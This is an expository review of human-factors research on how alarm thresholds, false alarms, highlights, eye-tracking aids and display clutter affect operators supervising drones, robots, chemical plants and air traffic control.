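An operator can depend on an alarm through compliance, which means acting when it sounds, and through reliance, which means relaxing and attending to something else when it is silent. For example, an operator might watch a map of nearby aircraft while a detector monitors the drones' batteries. The operator shows compliance by bringing a drone home when the battery alarm sounds, and reliance by leaving the battery readings unchecked because there has been no alarm.

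Wickens and Colcombe adopt Joachim Meyer's account, in which false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. After several false battery alarms, the operator may respond to the next one slowly or not at all. After a drone comes down with an empty battery and no alarm, the operator will start checking the batteries by eye, which takes attention away from the map. A lower threshold should therefore reduce compliance and increase reliance. Its effect on the operator's other work is hard to predict, because the operator has less reason to check the raw data but gets more interruptions. Wickens and Colcombe call the earlier experiments on this ambiguous.

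Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, found that the number of misses can matter even when it is small. In one experiment, participants could check a green light, which meant "no fault", against other data. They hardly ever did so when 98% of green lights were correct, but checked about 40% of them when 93% were correct.

Manzey and colleagues saw no sign that false alarms also reduced reliance, but they had not designed their experiments to look for this effect. They cite other researchers who did find one, so the two kinds of damage may be less separate than Meyer's account implies.

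### Crying wolf

Researchers call the loss of compliance after false alarms the cry-wolf effect. It is one cause of alarm fatigue, which can also result from correct alarms that need no action, such as many of the alarms that ships' engineers silence.

Manzey and colleagues summarise two experiments from 1995. Getty and colleagues found that people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true, but were clearly slower when only 25% were. James Bliss and colleagues set the share of true alarms at 25%, 50% or 75%. Most participants responded to roughly the same share of alarms as they believed to be true, which is known as probability matching.

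Probability matching feels like a sensible compromise but produces more errors than a simpler policy. Suppose that 30% of alarms are true, nobody can check them, and both kinds of error cost the same. Someone who responds to a random 30% of them makes the right decision in

0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58%

of cases. Someone who ignores every alarm is right in 70%.

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with a total of 256 people to find out when operators ignore alarms. In a simulated chemical plant, participants did sums to order chemicals while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product. The system flagged 80% of faulty containers (its hit rate) and 40% of sound ones (its false-alarm rate). The researchers varied how many containers were faulty, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were true, depending on the group. Participants practised on 100 containers with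 feedback and then saw the true figures, so they knew how reliable their alarms were.

In the first experiment, 56 students could not check whether an alarm was true. Those whose alarms were true 70% or 90% of the time responded to almost all of them. Those whose alarms were true only 10% of the time responded to about 16% by the second half of the session. Of the 35 people whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them. Ignoring alarms was reasonable under the experiment's payment rules, because participants lost the same number of points for a miss as for a false alarm. In a real plant it could be disastrous, and Manzey and colleagues recommend clear orders to respond to every alarm where misses are much more serious than false alarms.

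In the second experiment, 80 new participants could check each container. A check took about eight seconds, during which they could not order chemicals, but it always showed the container's true state. The cry-wolf effect nearly vanished. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, people checked most of them and made the right decision on about 98% of alarms. But checking hurt their performance on the ordering task. Groups whose alarms were true half the time or less averaged 61 correct orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment. The results changed little in a third experiment, where each check took about 14 seconds.

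The fourth experiment restored the quicker check but gave participants another job, exchanging coolant between tanks. When 10% of alarms were true, participants now ignored most of them, and three of the 12 in that group ignored more than 90%. The participants were students in a simple simulation, but the results fit Sorkin and Woods's argument well. People kept responding to a poor alarm as long as they could verify it and had time to.

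### When false alarms did little harm

Wickens and Colcombe ran two experiments in which student pilots did better when an alert gave more false alarms. Each pilot used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a rectangle, to simulate flying, while watching a small map of other traffic in the corner of the screen. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and the pilot had to click on any that would come within three miles. The alert for these aircraft was right about 75% of the time.

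Twelve pilots used an alert that, across 80 aircraft, missed ten dangerous ones and gave ten false alarms. Another 12 used an alert with a lower threshold, which missed four and gave 16 false alarms. The pilots with the lower threshold distinguished dangerous aircraft from harmless ones much better (*d′* of 3.38 versus 1.89). Their tracking error was also about 11% smaller, probably because they could ignore the map while the alert was silent.

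The gain in accuracy is larger than the theory explains. The second alert was slightly more sensitive than the first, and Wickens and Colcombe suggest that slower responses gave the pilots more time to see where an aircraft was heading. They admit that they still cannot explain much of the improvement. The evidence on compliance is inconsistent. They write in their abstract that compliance fell as false alarms increased, but when they measured it by how quickly pilots responded to correct alerts, compliance with the ordinary on-off alert rose.

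About 70% of the alerts at the lower threshold were still true, compared with only 9% in the pump example. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their result to systems where well under half of the alerts are true.

Evidence from real control rooms is closer to that range. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 alerts that warned controllers of two aircraft getting too close. The alerts came from five air traffic control facilities, and 47% of them were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to respond late, or not at all, to true ones, and aircraft there did not come too close more often. Controllers were already watching the aircraft on radar, so they often acted before the alert appeared and could verify an alert at a glance. That resembles the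 second experiment in the simulated plant, where a quick check nearly eliminated the cry-wolf effect. However, a comparison between facilities is weaker evidence than an experiment, because the facilities may also differ in other ways, such as how busy or well run they are.

Some real systems produce a far higher proportion of false alarms than the simulated plant did. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) covers 315 conflict alerts from a system for upper airspace in West Africa over 11 months. Experts classified all but two as false. The least reliable alarms in the simulated plant were true one time in ten, so those experiments cannot show how controllers would respond to alerts that are true less than one time in a hundred.

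### Alarms that show how certain they are

A designer can use several thresholds instead of a single high or low one. Such an alarm, called a likelihood alarm, shows how probable a fault is, for instance with a yellow light for "possible fault" and a red one for "fault". The operator can then respond to a red light at once and leave a yellow one until there is time.

Robert Sorkin, Barry Kantowitz and Susan Kantowitz tested the idea in 1988. According to O'Brien and Feldman, participants judged the state of a system from digital gauges, with or without automated advice. The advice had either two levels (normal and malfunction) or four (certainly normal, possibly normal, possibly malfunctioning and certainly malfunctioning). Both kinds of advice made participants more accurate, and there were some signs that four levels helped more. Wickens and Colcombe add that participants also had a tracking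 task. The graded advice did not improve their tracking, but it helped them judge the system better when tracking was hard.

*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) reports later tests in Manzey's simulated plant. The tests compared a two-level alarm, which was true 43% of the time, with a three-level alarm whose red alarms were true 88% of the time and whose yellow warnings were true 29%. Participants responded to about 70% of the two-level alarms. With three levels, they responded to 99% of the red alarms and 31% of the yellow warnings. They ignored more alerts in total with the three-level alarm, but the ones they ignored were mostly yellow and mostly false. Trust and performance on both tasks were higher with the three-level alarm, and results were best when participants could also check the alerts.

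Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, then added a four-level alarm, which had an amber light between yellow and red. Amber alerts were true half the time. The 44 students could not check the alerts. Each alarm system gave 68 alerts in 100 trials, and about 29 of those alerts were true. The table gives the average number of alerts that participants acted on. The other columns are estimates that assume participants were equally likely to act on true and false alerts of the same colour.

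| Alarm system | Alerts acted on | Of these, true | Of these, false | True alerts ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 38 | 16 | 22 | 13 |
| Three levels | 28 | 18 | 10 | 12 |
| Four levels | 29 | 20 | 9 | 9 |

The estimates agree with Wiczorek and colleagues' measurements. Both likelihood alarms significantly reduced unnecessary actions, but neither significantly reduced misses, which are usually the more dangerous error. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a modest reduction in misses.

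It is also unclear whether the extra levels produced the benefit. People using the four-level alarm responded to all the red lights, most of the amber ones and almost none of the yellow, so they may have been treating it as an ordinary alarm with a higher threshold. Wiczorek and colleagues raise this possibility and cite earlier evidence that a higher threshold can improve compliance without increasing the number of faults that people and the alarm miss together. If they are right, a designer could get much the same benefit by raising the threshold of an ordinary alarm.

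Wickens and Colcombe found no general benefit from likelihood alerts and some harm. In their first experiment, tracking error was about 7% higher with the three-level alert than with the two-level one. The way they divided the levels may explain this. The amber alert marked aircraft that were hard to judge. It appeared 21 times in each 14-minute run of about 80 aircraft, and only ten of those were real conflicts, so it was right about half the time. The red alert was true 81% of the time, compared with 78% for the two-level alert, which was hardly an improvement. In the simulated plant, by contrast, splitting the alarm doubled the share of red alarms that were true.

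Rare faults create another difficulty, which these experiments could not show because at least 30% of their events were critical. Suppose the pumps get a yellow warning above 2.7 millimetres per second and a red alarm above 2.93. In 100,000 checks, the red alarm appears 194 times and is true about half the time. The yellow warning appears 904 times, but only about five of those warnings are true, or one in 180. Operators would soon learn to ignore it and would lose little by ignoring it. It would be better to list those 904 readings for the maintenance team, who can look for pumps that appear repeatedly.

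## Drawing the eye to one item and away from others

After a detector flags a reading, the operator still has to look at it. Designers often draw the eye to it with a highlight, such as a yellow background behind an icon. How much attention the highlight takes from other items depends on where the operator would have looked without it.

### Four reasons to look somewhere

Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, list four factors that predict where the operator of several robots will look. Salience is how much an item stands out. Effort is the work of moving the eyes there, which is greater for a second monitor than for the next icon. Expectancy is how likely the operator thinks it is that something will happen there, and value is how much it matters to see it. The initials give the SEEV model its name. In a simple version, each item gets a score:

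score = salience − effort + expectancy + value.

An item's share of the operator's looks is then its share of the total score. Here is an example with three icons and invented points:

| Icon | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Score | Share of looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 39% |
| Rotor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 33% |
| Distance to customer | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 28% |

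Suppose the wind icon turns yellow and its salience rises from 1 to 10. Its score becomes 16 out of a new total of 27, so it gets 59% of the looks. The rotor's share falls from 33% to 22%, although the rotor is as important as before. Moving the rotor icon to a second monitor would have a similar effect. If the move raised the effort of looking at it from 1 to 4, and nothing was highlighted, its share would fall from 33% to 20%.

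Expectancy and value depend on the job, while salience and effort depend largely on the display. Problems arise when some of these factors draw attention to an item and others don't. Wing's operators mostly ignored the weather text, which was valuable but rarely changed and didn't stand out.

### What a highlight gains and what it costs

Wu and Feit (2025), in *Understanding and Predicting Temporal Visual Attention Influenced by Dynamic Highlights*, measured the benefit and drawback of highlighting an icon on a dashboard with four drones and 32 icons. Their 28 participants came from Saarland University, and most had never flown a drone. Each watched the dashboard for four five-minute sessions, which Wu and Feit divided into 80 intervals of 15 seconds. In 64 intervals, one value became critical, such as a battery below 10% or a wind above 10 metres per second. In 33 of those, the icon also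 got a yellow background. Participants pressed the space bar when they noticed a critical value. They also had to keep track of all the other values, and 20 times during the experiment they answered a short questionnaire about two of the icons.

| Average during a critical event | Highlighted | Not highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Events detected | 96% | 75% |
| Response time | 1.3 s | 5.2 s |
| Fixations on the icons in the questions | 1.3 | 2.6 |
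| Moves from one icon to another | 2.5 per second | 3.1 per second |
| Situation awareness score | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The gain was large, but participants looked about half as often at the icons they would have to answer questions about. Within a second of the highlight appearing, the highlighted icon drew about half of all the attention on the icons, leaving the other 31 with about 1.6% each, half of an even share. The highlighted icon's share then fell, and after five seconds it was close to that of a critical icon without a highlight.

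Situation awareness barely changed, and chance could easily explain the difference. But this is weak evidence that highlights are harmless, because only five of the 20 questionnaires came during a highlighted event and 13 came during an unhighlighted one.

At 3.1 eye movements per second, an even sweep of 32 icons takes about ten seconds, so it would reach every critical icon at least once in its 15 seconds. Participants still missed a quarter of the events without highlights, so they must have neglected some icons or looked at a changed value without noticing that it was critical.

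Every session mixed highlighted and unhighlighted events, so the study did not measure how many events the same people would have caught on a dashboard that never highlighted anything. They may have searched less carefully because they expected a yellow icon. Also, only one value became critical at a time, so the study could not test whether someone who looked at a highlighted battery for two seconds would miss a rotor that stopped during that time.

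*Enhancing Saliency Prediction in Monitoring Tasks* (Wu and Feit, 2024), an earlier short report that apparently covers the same participants, also found that highlights drew the eyes faster. That finding is safer than those on how often and how long people looked at the critical icon. The 2024 report found no significant difference in either, while the 2025 paper found fewer and shorter looks when the icon was highlighted. The 2025 analysis used only the events that participants detected, which may explain the disagreement.

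### Highlights for a busy operator

An operator who is also talking on the radio has less attention to spare. In *Shifting Focus with HCEye*, Das, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether highlights still draw the eye under such a load. Their 27 participants looked at 150 web pages for five seconds each. Some pages had a highlight from the start, some got one after three seconds, and some had none. The researchers placed the highlights on parts of the page that people normally ignore. While looking, the participants either did nothing else, counted upwards in twos, or counted backwards from 800 in sevens.

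People missed more of the permanent highlights when counting backwards than when counting in twos, but the counting task made no significant difference to how many of the suddenly appearing highlights they missed. They also looked at the sudden highlights more often overall, although those were on the screen for only two seconds instead of five. Das and colleagues attribute this to the sudden change, which catches the eye much as movement does, even when the person is looking at a distant part of the screen.

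In this study too, highlighting one area drew attention away from the others. People explored fewer parts of a page that had a highlight, and looked at the highlighted area nearly twice as long as at the most eye-catching of the other areas. Browsing a web page is very different from supervising drones, which can crash. Still, the result suggests that an icon that has been yellow for ten minutes will do little to draw a busy operator's attention, much like a standing alarm.

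### Alerts that compete with each other

In real systems, several things often go wrong at once. Wan and Sarter (2024) studied this problem in *Attention Limitations in the Detection and Identification of Alarms in Close Temporal Proximity*. Their title distinguishes two tasks that are easy to confuse, detecting an alarm and identifying which one it is. Wu and Feit cite this work for the warning that highlights with poor timing, duration or frequency can mask critical information.

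In the SEEV example, if all three icons turn yellow, each has a salience of 10, and the scores become 16, 15 and 14. Their shares are then 36%, 33% and 31%, which is more even than before any were highlighted, so the display does less to separate the important icons from the unimportant ones.

Showing several highlights at once may also lose the time that a single highlight saves. Participants in the drone experiment took 1.3 seconds to respond to a single highlight. If four appear at once and the operator deals with them one by one at that speed, they will respond to the last after 5.3 seconds, about as long as participants took to respond to an event with no highlight (5.2 seconds). The comparison is rough, since an operator might take in two neighbouring icons at a glance, or need much longer than 1.3 seconds to decide what to do about the first.

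Alerts can also cause operators to miss other useful messages. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, built a program that advises the operator of a simulated search-and-rescue fleet. The drones send an alert whenever their cameras may have found a person, and the program suggests actions, such as changing a drone's altitude. In a preliminary test, the alerts and the advice appeared in separate tabs. Operators felt pressed to respond to the alerts and often missed important advice. Barr and colleagues then put all the messages in one list, with a different colour for each kind.

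A single list saves the operator from switching tabs but doesn't reduce the number of messages to read. The same system also puts a time limit on an alert when a drone is fairly unsure that it has seen a person, which probably helps more. If the operator doesn't have time to look, the drone keeps scanning around the spot, then either drops the alert or raises a more confident one. An operator who is already dealing with a confident sighting can therefore safely leave the doubtful one for a while.

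### Warnings beside a map of robots

Highlights may also change how an operator works between alerts. Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024) looked for such changes in *Show Me What's Wrong*. Participants watched simulated robots follow planned paths on a map. Every five seconds, a robot began to drift off its path at an angle of 15 degrees. Unless the participant redirected it within six seconds, the robot either returned to its path on its own or stopped.

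The experiment used a 2×2 design that varied the number of robots (three or six) and whether a list beside the map showed a warning icon for a drifting robot. Each participant did all four combinations, for two and a half minutes each. Bahodi and colleagues analysed data from 21 of the 22 participants, excluding one who had preferred to watch the robots without intervening.

The warnings made participants 2.1 seconds faster at bringing a drifting robot back when they watched six robots, and 1.0 second faster when they watched three. Going from three robots to six slowed people down by 1.2 seconds without warnings, but by an insignificant 0.2 seconds with them. The total number of drifts stayed the same, so the extra robots added places to search but not problems to solve. In the sessions with six robots, the median number that stopped completely fell from two to zero with warnings.

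The gain in points was smaller. Participants earned 10 points per second for each robot on its path, 5 for a drifting one and none for a stopped one. Six robots could therefore earn at most

6 × 10 × 150 s = 9,000 points.

Warnings raised the average score by about 172 points, or 2%. A robot lost only 10 points for two seconds of drifting. In a real field, where a drifting robot might run over a crop or a person, the same two seconds could matter far more.

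In interviews, more than half of the participants said that when they had warnings, they used the map mainly to steer robots back and no longer to monitor them. One started by watching the robots but soon found it "much easier to just watch for the warning signs". Another lost track of the other robots while fixing one, and returned to the list to find that a new robot had gone astray. Six participants still preferred the map.

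Bahodi and colleagues conclude that explicit alerts can make operators lose their overview. This may well be true, but their evidence is what participants said afterwards. They did not track eye movements or test what participants knew about the robots' positions. Ignoring the map was also a sensible strategy in this experiment, because the only thing that could go wrong was a robot leaving its path, and the list showed this every time.

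Five participants suggested improving the layout by putting the warnings on the map itself, and the SEEV model supports this. A warning in a separate list draws the operator's eyes away from the robots, and looking back takes effort. If the warning is on the map, the operator can look at it and also see what the neighbouring robots are doing.

### Highlighting only what the operator doesn't know

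If every highlight has a downside, a display should not highlight something the operator has already seen. A fixed rule, such as "highlight every critical value for five seconds", ignores what the operator has seen. Klößner and colleagues built a prototype that tries to account for this using reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

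At each small time step, the prototype's state consists of the true value of each of the 32 icons, what the operator believes each value to be, and which icons are highlighted. The program chooses which icons to highlight next. The drones then move, and a model of human gaze gives each icon a probability that the operator looks at it next. Highlighting an icon raises its probability. The simulation picks one icon at random according to these probabilities and corrects the operator's belief about it.

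The reward is always zero or negative, so the program learns to keep the penalties small:

*R* = −(sum over all icons of *w* × |true value − believed value|) − *H* × (number of highlights).

The weight *w* expresses how important a value is. It is 100 for a rotor and 1 for the distance to the drone's destination. Klößner and colleagues set *H*, the penalty for each highlight, at 500.

Suppose that a rotor stops. Its value changes from 1 to 0 while the operator still believes it to be 1, so the mistake costs 100 points at every step until the operator looks. A highlight that lasts for one step costs 500. It pays only if it gets the operator to notice more than

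500 ÷ 100 = 5 steps

sooner. (Reinforcement learning usually gives later penalties a little less weight, which would raise this figure somewhat.)

Whether a highlight saves that many steps depends on the operator's habits. Let *p* be the chance that the operator looks at the failed rotor's icon in any one step without a highlight, and *q* the chance with one. On average, a one-step highlight brings the first look forward by

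(*q* − *p*) ÷ *p* steps.

If *q* is one half, roughly the peak that Wu and Feit measured, the highlight saves 15 steps, or 1,500 points, for an operator who looks at all 32 icons equally often (*p* = 1/32). That is well above the 500 points it must save to be worthwhile. For an operator who already spends an eighth of all looks on that icon, the highlight saves only three steps, or 300 points, so the program should not highlight the same failure.

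The reward produces some behaviour that a designer of alarms would not expect. In an example from the paper, one drone meets a dangerous wind just as its failed rotor starts working again. The program highlights the recovered rotor because the operator believes it is still broken. The simulated operator happens to look at the wind first and then at the rotor. The program then removes the highlight and leaves the still-dangerous wind unmarked, because the operator now knows about both.

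This is efficient if knowing about a danger is enough. But the reward has no term for whether the operator responds to the wind. The simulated operator also learns a value perfectly from one look and never forgets it, whereas real people look at changed values without noticing the change.

Klößner and colleagues tested the prototype only on simulated users. They report that it often highlighted the right things but sometimes failed to highlight critical events when a highlight would most likely have helped. They note that the program avoids highlights if the penalty is too high or if the gaze model gives too low a chance that the operator will look at a highlighted icon.

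The choice of gaze model makes the second explanation quite plausible. The prototype uses TASED-Net, a model that predicts where people look in videos, after further training on gaze data from drone monitoring. Wu and Feit had compared TASED-Net with their own new model. A highlighted icon's share of attention, calculated from TASED-Net's predictions, showed little of the sharp rise and fall seen in real participants. The average error was 0.11, compared with 0.05 for the best version of their own model. If the simulated operator responds too weakly to highlights, the program will learn that highlights are rarely worth 500 points.

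The penalty is also open to dispute. Klößner and colleagues justify it partly by the attention that a highlight takes from other items. The simulation already models this effect, since the operator's beliefs about the other icons go out of date while the operator looks at the highlighted one. The fixed penalty of 500 should therefore cover only the remaining harms, such as annoyance and alarm fatigue, and no one has measured how large those are compared with a stopped rotor.

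### Displays that follow the eyes

An eye tracker can replace some of this guesswork by recording where the operator looks. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) tested this in a simulated military command centre with three 70-inch screens and a tabletop display. The participants, 25 students, most with military training, had to bring a convoy safely through hostile territory while three drones searched for missiles ahead of it. When something important changed, the system showed a message, a change of colour or a blinking box only if the participant did not look at the relevant part of the main screen within three seconds.

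Each participant did one mission with this aid and one without. Jei and colleagues scored each mission out of 100, with half the points for the convoy's remaining health and the rest for speed and for reporting late air strikes. Overall, scores were significantly higher with the aid, but the difference was significant only among participants who did the unaided mission first. Those who had the aid first scored about the same on both missions.

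Jei and colleagues suggest that people need some experience before such an aid helps them, but ordinary practice could produce the same pattern. If the aid and a first practice mission each add ten points, people who get the aid second improve by 20 points, while people who get it first show no change because the ten points they gain from practice offset the ten they lose with the aid. About half of the participants did the missions in each order, so practice alone would not produce an overall advantage for the aid. However, with about 12 people in each group, the size of that advantage is very uncertain.

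After an interruption, the median time to the first complex decision was 7 seconds with the aid and 11 without, but times varied so much that the difference was not significant. In the interviews, 88% of participants said they hadn't noticed the cues. Jei and colleagues suggest that the cues may have worked unconsciously. A simpler explanation is that people used the messages without realising they were special, since some participants described moving a drone after reading that another had been destroyed.

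The three-second rule is cruder than the reinforcement-learning prototype. It does not weigh a lost drone against a lost radio link, or learn about the operator. Its great advantage is that it reacts to a real person's eyes and researchers have tested it on people. It also has practical limits that a simulation avoids. The eye tracker could not be calibrated properly for two participants in the session with the aid. The tracker covered only the main screen, and someone looking at the tabletop could miss a blinking box on the main screen, so the team is now also testing sounds.

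Both approaches assume that operators know the state of whatever they have looked at, which is unsafe because change blindness can make people miss a change even while looking at it. Zhou and colleagues point out that an eye tracker also cannot show why the operator's gaze moved. Their tool, Attune, records people's gaze while they watch videos of two robots, then replays selected gaze shifts and prompts them to explain each one. A designer could use the answers to learn what tends to distract a particular operator. However, people may misremember their reasons, and an operator on duty cannot stop to explain every glance.

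### The items that never light up

The greatest long-term risk is that operators stop looking at anything that isn't highlighted. After a month in which every problem came with a yellow icon, they have little reason to expect one behind a plain icon, which in SEEV terms lowers their expectancy for plain icons. The same reliance made people in Manzey's simulated plant stop checking a green light that was nearly always right.

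Average performance can hide this. Say that a display highlights 90 of every 100 critical events, and that operators catch 96% of those, as in the drone experiment. Say also that they have nearly stopped scanning and catch only 20% of the other ten, which is an invented figure. They then notice

90 × 0.96 + 10 × 0.20 ≈ 88

events out of 100. People in the drone experiment caught 75% of the events without highlights, so the display looks like a clear success. But eight of the ten events it did not highlight go unnoticed. Those ten are unlikely to be a random sample. They are the events that the designers didn't foresee or the sensors couldn't detect, and for these the operator is the only protection.

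None of the experiments lasted long enough to show how far scanning declines. Participants spent 20 minutes on the drone dashboard and 10 minutes in total with the Aalborg robots. The Aalborg interviews suggest that the decline can begin within minutes when the alerts are reliable.

Bahodi and colleagues recommend that designers encourage novices to scan the whole display, as pilots learn to scan their instruments and the horizon. An adaptive display could also help by highlighting an ordinary value because the operator has not looked at it for a long time. The reward in the drone prototype already partly supports this, because it penalises any outdated belief, not only those about dangers. Occasional prompts to check a healthy drone's battery would take some attention, but they would keep the operator looking over the whole fleet. They would not help with a hazard that has no icon, such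 as smoke that only a camera could show.

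## Information density and clutter

Adding an icon for a hazard that lacks one takes attention from the other icons, and removing an icon may hide information the operator needs. Designers often treat this as a question of how busy a screen should be, but "busy" can mean several things, and a display can be busy in one sense without being busy in the others.

### Density, complexity, clutter and relevance

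Information density is the amount of information shown per unit of display area. If the drone dashboard's 32 values fill a screen of 600 square centimetres, the density is about 0.05 values per square centimetre. Moving two of the four drones to a second screen of the same size halves the density, but the operator still has 32 values to check.

Visual complexity is the amount of variety in an image, including its edges, colours and irregular shapes. A photograph of a forest behind the icons on a drone dashboard would make the display much more complex without adding any information about the drones.

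Clutter is displayed material that makes the information needed for a task harder to find or read. The vision scientist Ruth Rosenholtz and her colleagues, quoted in *Predicting human complexity perception of real-world scenes*, also include poor presentation and organisation of items when these make people worse at some task. A US National Science Foundation grant summary describes her idea that clutter begins when it becomes difficult to add an item without harming performance. That point depends on the arrangement, shape and colour of the items as well as their number. Moacdieh and Sarter (2017), in *The Effects of Data Density, Display Organization, and Stress on Search Performance*, treat density and organisation as the two main aspects of clutter, and note that how much each contributes is not well understood.

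Which information is relevant depends on what the operator is trying to decide. A drone's distance to its customer matters when the operator is judging whether the battery will last, but not when a rotor has just stopped.

A display with more data can be easier to use than one with less, as two invented displays for supervising four drones illustrate. The first has all 32 values in a grid, with a row of eight for each drone. Each value is a dot on a short bar, and the middle of the bar is the normal value. When all is well, the dots form eight straight columns, so an experienced operator can spot one that is out of line without reading a number. The second display has only four large battery percentages. Drone 3 is at 34%, but the operator cannot tell whether that is enough to get home, because the distance and the wind are on another screen.

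| | Grid of 32 dots | Four battery percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Information density | High | Low |
| Visual complexity | Moderate, because the pattern is regular | Low |
| Clutter | Low for an expert looking for an odd value | Low |
| Relevance | Covers every value the operator has to check | Lacks what the operator needs to decide about drone 3 |

In an experiment with a simulated surveillance drone, Kaber's *Utility of Automation Function Transparency and Usability in Supervisory Control* measured the harm from omitting relevant information. Each of the 48 participants, none of whom had supervised drones before, used one of three interfaces. The standard interface showed each system value beside its normal range. A stripped-down one showed only the value, so participants had to remember the range or look it up in a document. An enhanced one showed the range and added an alert icon when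 a value left it.

| | Value only | Value and range | Value, range and alert icon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings detected | 81% | 92% | 95% |
| Detection time | 9.7 s | 9.8 s | 4.1 s |
| Workload rating (0–100) | 49 | 44 | 37 |

The range helped participants detect more warnings but did not make them faster. The icon more than halved their detection time but did not significantly increase the number they detected. Participants with the least information on their screens rated their workload highest, although the difference between the first two groups was not significant.

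The interfaces also differed in other ways, such as the stripped-down version having no grid lines on the map and listing its menu items in random order, so we cannot tell from the workload ratings how much the ranges alone helped. Kaber also tested what participants knew, and those with the stripped-down version did worst. But one sample question was about the normal range of the drone's altitude, which the other groups may have read off their screens.

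### Three ways to measure clutter

Researchers measure clutter from the image itself, from people's opinions, or from how long people take to find something.

The simplest image statistic is the number of objects, which *Clutter costs in head-mounted displays* calls numerosity clutter. *Unveiling the Role of Theory of Mind*, a brain-imaging study that controlled for picture complexity, defines three others. Edge density is the share of pixels that lie on an edge. Feature congestion combines the variation in colour, brightness and orientation. Subband entropy measures how unpredictable these features are across the image, so a regular pattern scores low. The size of a compressed image file works in much the same way, because a simple picture can be compressed more than a complicated one of the same dimensions, as *Visual Complexity and Affect* explains.

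A designer can calculate these statistics easily, before anyone has used the display, but they can miss changes that make it harder to search. If the columns in each row of the dot grid are shuffled, so that the wind is third for one drone and seventh for the next, the number of dots stays the same and the edge density hardly changes, but finding the strongest wind takes much longer.

Ratings can reflect what a display means to the people who use it. In *Measurement and Modeling of Display Clutter in Advanced Flight Deck Technologies*, Stelzer, Kaber and colleagues (2012) studied the impressions of six commercial pilots, a small sample for this purpose, who flew simulated approaches with low, medium and high clutter. Dickerson et al. (2023), writing about nuclear control rooms, warn that surveys often need large samples to detect a difference between groups, and suggest measuring a display's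 physical properties or people's performance with it when it has few users.

Search time is the measure closest to what an operator does. It is related to clutter, but not always strongly. In *Active visual search in naturalistic environments reflects individual differences*, people looked for targets in immersive real-world scenes, and the correlation between clutter and search time was about 0.6, so clutter accounted for a little over a third of the variation. In *Which emphasis technique to use*, 48 people searched charts for an emphasised item. They were slower when there was more clutter, but clutter accounted for less than 1% of the variation in their search times.

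Clutter can seem to help by one measure and hurt by another, even when both come from the same searches. *Development of a quantitative measurement on visual clutter in see through display* reports how quickly pilots found targets on a simulated cockpit display at four levels of clutter. From the first level to the second, the average time fell from 2.8 to 2.6 seconds, possibly because the researchers added clutter by enlarging the symbols, which made them easier to read. But the number of searches that took more than ten seconds rose from 2 out of 198 to 8 out of 211. Both changes could be due to chance. At the highest level, one search in five took more than ten seconds. These long searches matter more than the average for an operator who has to catch a short event.

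Findings about clutter also depend on which area a researcher measures. *Facial expression, size, and clutter* distinguishes the density around one object, which can make that object hard to recognise, from the density of the whole image. *Fixation durations in scene viewing* describes a study in which the time people's eyes rested on each spot during the first second of a search was related to the clutter of the whole scene, but not to the clutter right around that spot. A designer who measures the whole screen may therefore prefer a different layout from one who measures the area around an alarm.

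None of these methods is good at detecting missing information. The four battery percentages would score very well on edge density and probably on ratings, and people would find any of the numbers at once. To discover that information is missing, a researcher has to ask participants to do the operator's real task, such as deciding whether drone 3 should turn back.

### Grey screens and a hierarchy of displays

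Many plants use what engineers call high-performance displays, an approach closely associated with ISA-101, the International Society of Automation's standard for operator screens. A strong colour draws the eye whether or not it means anything. If running pumps are green, water pipes are blue and hot pipes are red, a red alarm has to compete with all of them. High-performance displays therefore draw the normal plant in grey and keep strong colours for abnormal states. They also show few values at a time and put the rest on other screens.

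*Evaluating Skill-, Rule-, and Knowledge-Based Design* (Vargas, 2015) describes the usual four-level display hierarchy. Level 1 is the overview display, which shows the condition of the whole plant at a glance. Level 2 shows one functional area, level 3 one piece of equipment, and level 4 the details of a component. In a refinery, an operator who sees on the overview that the crude oil heater is too hot might open the heater's screen, then the screen for its fuel pump, and finally the diagnostic readings for the pump's motor. Each step down takes some effort and may cover the previous screen.

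*Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (Hill, Kovesdi and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to the particle accelerator at Fermilab, an American physics laboratory where operators watch the particle beam and correct its course. The guide recommends a "dull screen", which shows normal equipment in grey and abnormal changes in a salient colour such as red. Its display hierarchy has only two levels. "Comfort displays" show the whole crew the state of the accelerator, and task screens give each operator the details and controls for a particular job. Critical alarms must appear on every relevant page so that operators don't have to search for them.

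The palette is less dull than the principle. It gives a meaning to eight colours besides black, white and greys:

| Colour | Main meaning |
|---|---|
| Red | Critical alarm |
| Orange | Lower-priority alert |
| Yellow | Alert that the operator must acknowledge |
| Cyan | Alert set up by maintenance or engineering staff |
| Green | Live value |
| Blue | Set value, or something to click |
| Purple | Something already clicked, or historical data |
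| Magenta | Faulty data |

Live values are shown in green and are among the most common items on an operator's screen, so even a healthy accelerator produces a lot of green. The colour separates current readings from the grey background on a chart, but it also competes with alarms for the operator's attention. Hill and colleagues say they may still change the colours after testing them with users.

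Hill and colleagues also recommend combining related readings into one indicator. An interlock is a safety mechanism that stops equipment from running unless certain conditions hold. If an interlock has ten conditions, a single "met" or "unmet" can replace ten readings, and the operator can open the details when necessary. However, the indicator shows "met" whether a temperature is one degree below its limit or 30. They also want operators to be able to see trouble coming, for example from the rising temperature of a cavity that accelerates the beam. For that, the operator needs the temperature as well as the indicator.

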